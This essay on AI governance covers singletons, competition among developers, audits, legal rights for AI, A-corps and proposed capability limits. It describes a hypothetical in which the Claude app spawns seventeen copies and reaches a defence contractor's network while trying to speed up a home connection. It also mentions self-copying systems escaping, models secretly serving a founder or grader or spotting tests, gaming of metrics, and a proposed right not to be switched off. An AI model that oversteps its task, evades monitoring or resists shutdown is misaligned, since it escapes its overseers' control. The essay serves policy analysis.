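The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls the extreme case of central control a singleton, a world order with a single decision-making body at the highest level. That body can prevent threats to its supremacy and control the most important features of its territory. It could be a democratic world government, a dictator or a superintelligent machine. Bostrom argued in 2004 that only a singleton could reliably stop evolution from replacing beings who enjoy their lives with beings who merely compete well.

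A singleton removes the competition at the top that drives displacement in the selection account. The ownership account is only about who rules and who benefits, and the definition of a singleton does not specify either.

An example with invented numbers makes the conflict precise. Suppose that over ten years each AI developer has a 5% chance of letting a self-copying system escape and a 5% chance of coming under the control of a group that wants to seize power. The group must control at least six out of ten developers to succeed.

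| | One developer | Ten independent developers |
|---|---|---|
| A self-copying system escapes | 5% | 40% |
| One group controls most of the AI | 5% | Less than 0.001% |

Each additional developer makes an escape more likely, because one failure anywhere is enough, but makes a seizure of power harder, because most of the developers would have to fail. Real companies are much less independent than the developers in the table, because they share investors, cloud suppliers and a government that could take over several at once. Ten companies would therefore offer less protection against a seizure of power than the table shows. Competition might also raise the 5% chance of an escape.

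However, the two remedies don't correspond neatly to the two accounts. A worldwide capital tax, the ownership account's remedy, needs an authority that no country can defy. Competition between states could ruin any country that redistributed too generously, so people who want to spread wealth across the world may need something close to a singleton.

Another conflict is over whether people should keep the power to cause serious disruption. Trammell and Patel suggest that people whom the economy no longer needs could keep a say in politics if many of them still had this power. They compare this to going to the gym once work no longer keeps people fit. Absolute control over dangerous technology would take that power away, but leaving people with it is frightening, since Trammell and Patel's example is a worker who threatens to release a virus.

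### Central rules and dispersed command

The table assumes that whoever controls the copying of AI systems also commands them. A government could separate the two by forbidding every developer to release self-copying agents, while many companies, universities and public bodies owned the models and decided how to use them. This would centralize control over one dangerous activity, much as aviation regulators can ground an aircraft without owning an airline.

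The regulator would still need protection from capture. Several governments could share control, with every very large training run requiring the consent of them all. A would-be dictator would then have to win over every government, but a single government could block useful work to extract concessions. The arrangement would also have to cover the finished model's weights, or the country that held them could stop cooperating.

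States have tried something like this before. In 1946 the United States proposed an international authority that would own or manage all dangerous nuclear activities, and no country could have used a veto to block punishment for breaking the rules. The Soviet Union wanted the United States to destroy its bombs first, and the plan failed. An AI agreement faces a similar problem, because the leading country has to give something up before it can be sure that the others will.

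Audits could serve both aims as well. Amodei wants outside evaluators to work inside each leading company with nearly the access employees have, and to examine both its training methods and its finished models. The evaluators could also test whom a system obeys by sending it the same improper request in the name of a customer, then the chief executive, then a government minister, and by searching the training data for examples that reward loyalty to one person. The same investigation could uncover a model that secretly serves a founder or one that serves its grader, although a capable model might recognise the test.

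An audit can't fix a machine that openly and perfectly obeys a bad owner. The evaluators would also have to report to someone the chief executive can't dismiss.

### Legal rights and property for AI

Legal rights for AI systems are a good test of these remedies because a machine's right to hold property would affect both which machines spread and who gets rich. Hendrycks warned in 2023 that AI agents might take on human traits that appeal to people's compassion, and that governments might then grant them a right not to be switched off. In *Suicidal Compassion* (2026), Hendrycks adds that utilitarians at AI companies imagine a cosmos full of blissful AI systems and might risk human extinction to create it.

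Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, also opposes rights for AI. The L.A. Times' *If we say AIs deserve rights, it could start to believe it* (2026) reports his concern that Anthropic trains Claude on a document that treats Claude's consciousness as an open question, and that such a model could start to believe it deserves rights. *The Rights Monster* (Hoel and Aguirre, 2026) argues that current neural networks are unlikely to be conscious, and that even a conscious one would be a poor candidate for personhood, partly because the most advanced systems increasingly work as swarms. Swarms would certainly make voting rights absurd, because the owner of a data centre could create a million voters overnight.

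In *AI #197*, Zvi Mowshowitz describes a paper from the Center for AI Safety, which Hendrycks directs, that proposes the "neutralization" of AI systems to remove any grounds for claiming that they deserve rights. Mowshowitz thinks this would damage alignment and make people and machines adversaries. He would prefer not to build such systems at all.

*How to Count AIs* opens with a story about a practical problem. The Claude app offers to speed up a user's slow home internet connection, and the user accepts. Claude starts seventeen copies of itself, which consult agents from other companies. Three months later the FBI arrives because the home network has been using a defence contractor's network, and nobody can work out which agent was responsible.

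One proposal is the algorithmic corporation, or A-corp, a company that people own and AI systems run. It could hold property, sign contracts and be a defendant in court. Every official action would need the A-corp's digital certificate, which investigators could trace to a human owner. The systems in charge would need the A-corp's money for computing power, so they would have a reason to avoid fines and to keep out agents with other goals. A-corps that managed this badly would go bankrupt. The proposal therefore deliberately uses natural selection to produce organisations that respond to the law.

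Fines deter only a company that can pay them. Suppose an A-corp with $50,000 could make $20,000 from an activity with a 10% chance of causing $1 million of damage. The average damage is $100,000, so it should refrain. But it can lose at most $70,000, including the gain, or $7,000 on average, so it goes ahead. Compulsory insurance would help, because an insurer liable for all the damage would charge more than the $20,000 gain.

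As with ordinary firms, selection might also favour A-corps that pay their owners little. The human owners could stop this if they could always withdraw the money or close the company. But if one A-corp could own another, the chain of owners might become too long for any person to follow.

Giving AI systems property might lead them to defend the courts, as some supporters hope, but it would also let them bid against people for land and energy. A law could reduce that danger by letting A-corps hold money to pay for computing and damages but not land or power stations. Supporters of the ownership account would still object that one rich person could own ten thousand A-corps and employ nobody.

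Giving AI systems a right to exist may be less dangerous than giving them a right to property. Alexander and Simon (2026) argue in *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* that US law could recognise an AI system as a person and still require an off-switch, if the switch suspended the system and stored its weights and current state. Permanent deletion would be harder to justify. Suspension fits the selection account well, because a stored system isn't being copied and so can't spread. Due process would also restrain whoever controlled the switch, which would matter if a president wanted to disable a rival's machines.

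### Limits on every developer

On 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they write that people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned system if it were vastly beyond their understanding. The limits would rise as safety techniques and human abilities improved. A developer would have to show that its safeguards were good enough before passing each limit, and the first test would focus on whether people can still monitor what the models do.

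Altman and Brockman's reasoning about companies resembles the selection account. They say OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September at "a real competitive cost", and they want common standards so that caution doesn't put a company at a disadvantage. They want many companies to succeed because competition helps prevent a concentration of power. That partly addresses the ownership account, but their plan puts no new limit on what a company's leaders may do with a model that stays below the threshold. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* points out that the plan also names no one to verify compliance and sets no penalty for breaking the rules.

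Their proposed yardstick is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next token in text it hasn't seen. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, chief scientist Jakub Pachocki says the company has tracked this measure for years. On a logarithmic scale called loss, where lower is better, GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91, and the latest models below 0.8.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomes the idea of a shared measure and publishes Anthropic's own figures, but points out that loss takes no account of reinforcement learning. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI"AI 限速"倡议* gives his comparison of OpenAI's models, using Anthropic's version of an index that combines many capability tests:

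| Model | Loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which was more capable. Kaplan also warns that developers could game the measure, and that limiting loss alone would push them towards more reinforcement learning, which risks producing models that seek reward. The selection account applies here too, because the methods that spread would be the ones the limit doesn't count. Kaplan would combine capability tests with outside auditors, direct tests of whether models can evade monitoring, and a waiting period before a company uses a new model to build its successor.

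Amodei wants Congress to make such rules compulsory. He believes a single company could endanger the public by abandoning its voluntary commitments, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). Public agencies or licensed testers would examine the models, and the authorities could block training as well as release. He suggests a waiting period of 60 to 90 days, while Anthropic plans to try one of 14 days on its own. The gap could mean that competition limits how careful a company can be, or just that the owners prefer a shorter wait. Anthropic has also postponed training its next model by at least six weeks, so competition evidently leaves the leading companies some room to slow down.

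Who would benefit from the limits depends on how they are designed. A fixed ceiling on capability helps followers, who can catch up while the leader waits. A requirement to prove safety helps companies that can afford the tests. A limit on perplexity alone helps whoever is best at reinforcement learning.

Rules that delay only public release are the most worrying for anyone who fears the owners. A company could keep using its strongest model privately for six months while everyone else used an older one. Amodei's proposal reduces this danger by covering internal training and use, and its waiting period would stop a company from immediately using a new model to extend its lead.

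Limits in one country might also favour its rivals. Amodei rejects a complete pause partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, which is a worry about who will own the machines. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind American ones, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't learn from American progress. If American developers slowed down, Chinese developers would have less to copy, so the United States could probably slow down somewhat without losing its lead. But when Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, nobody had a clear answer (*Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*).

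Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would go further than either company and ban superintelligence, as Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* reports. A ban that held everywhere would end the race without a winner. But American law can't impose one on China, and existing models would still belong to the same owners.
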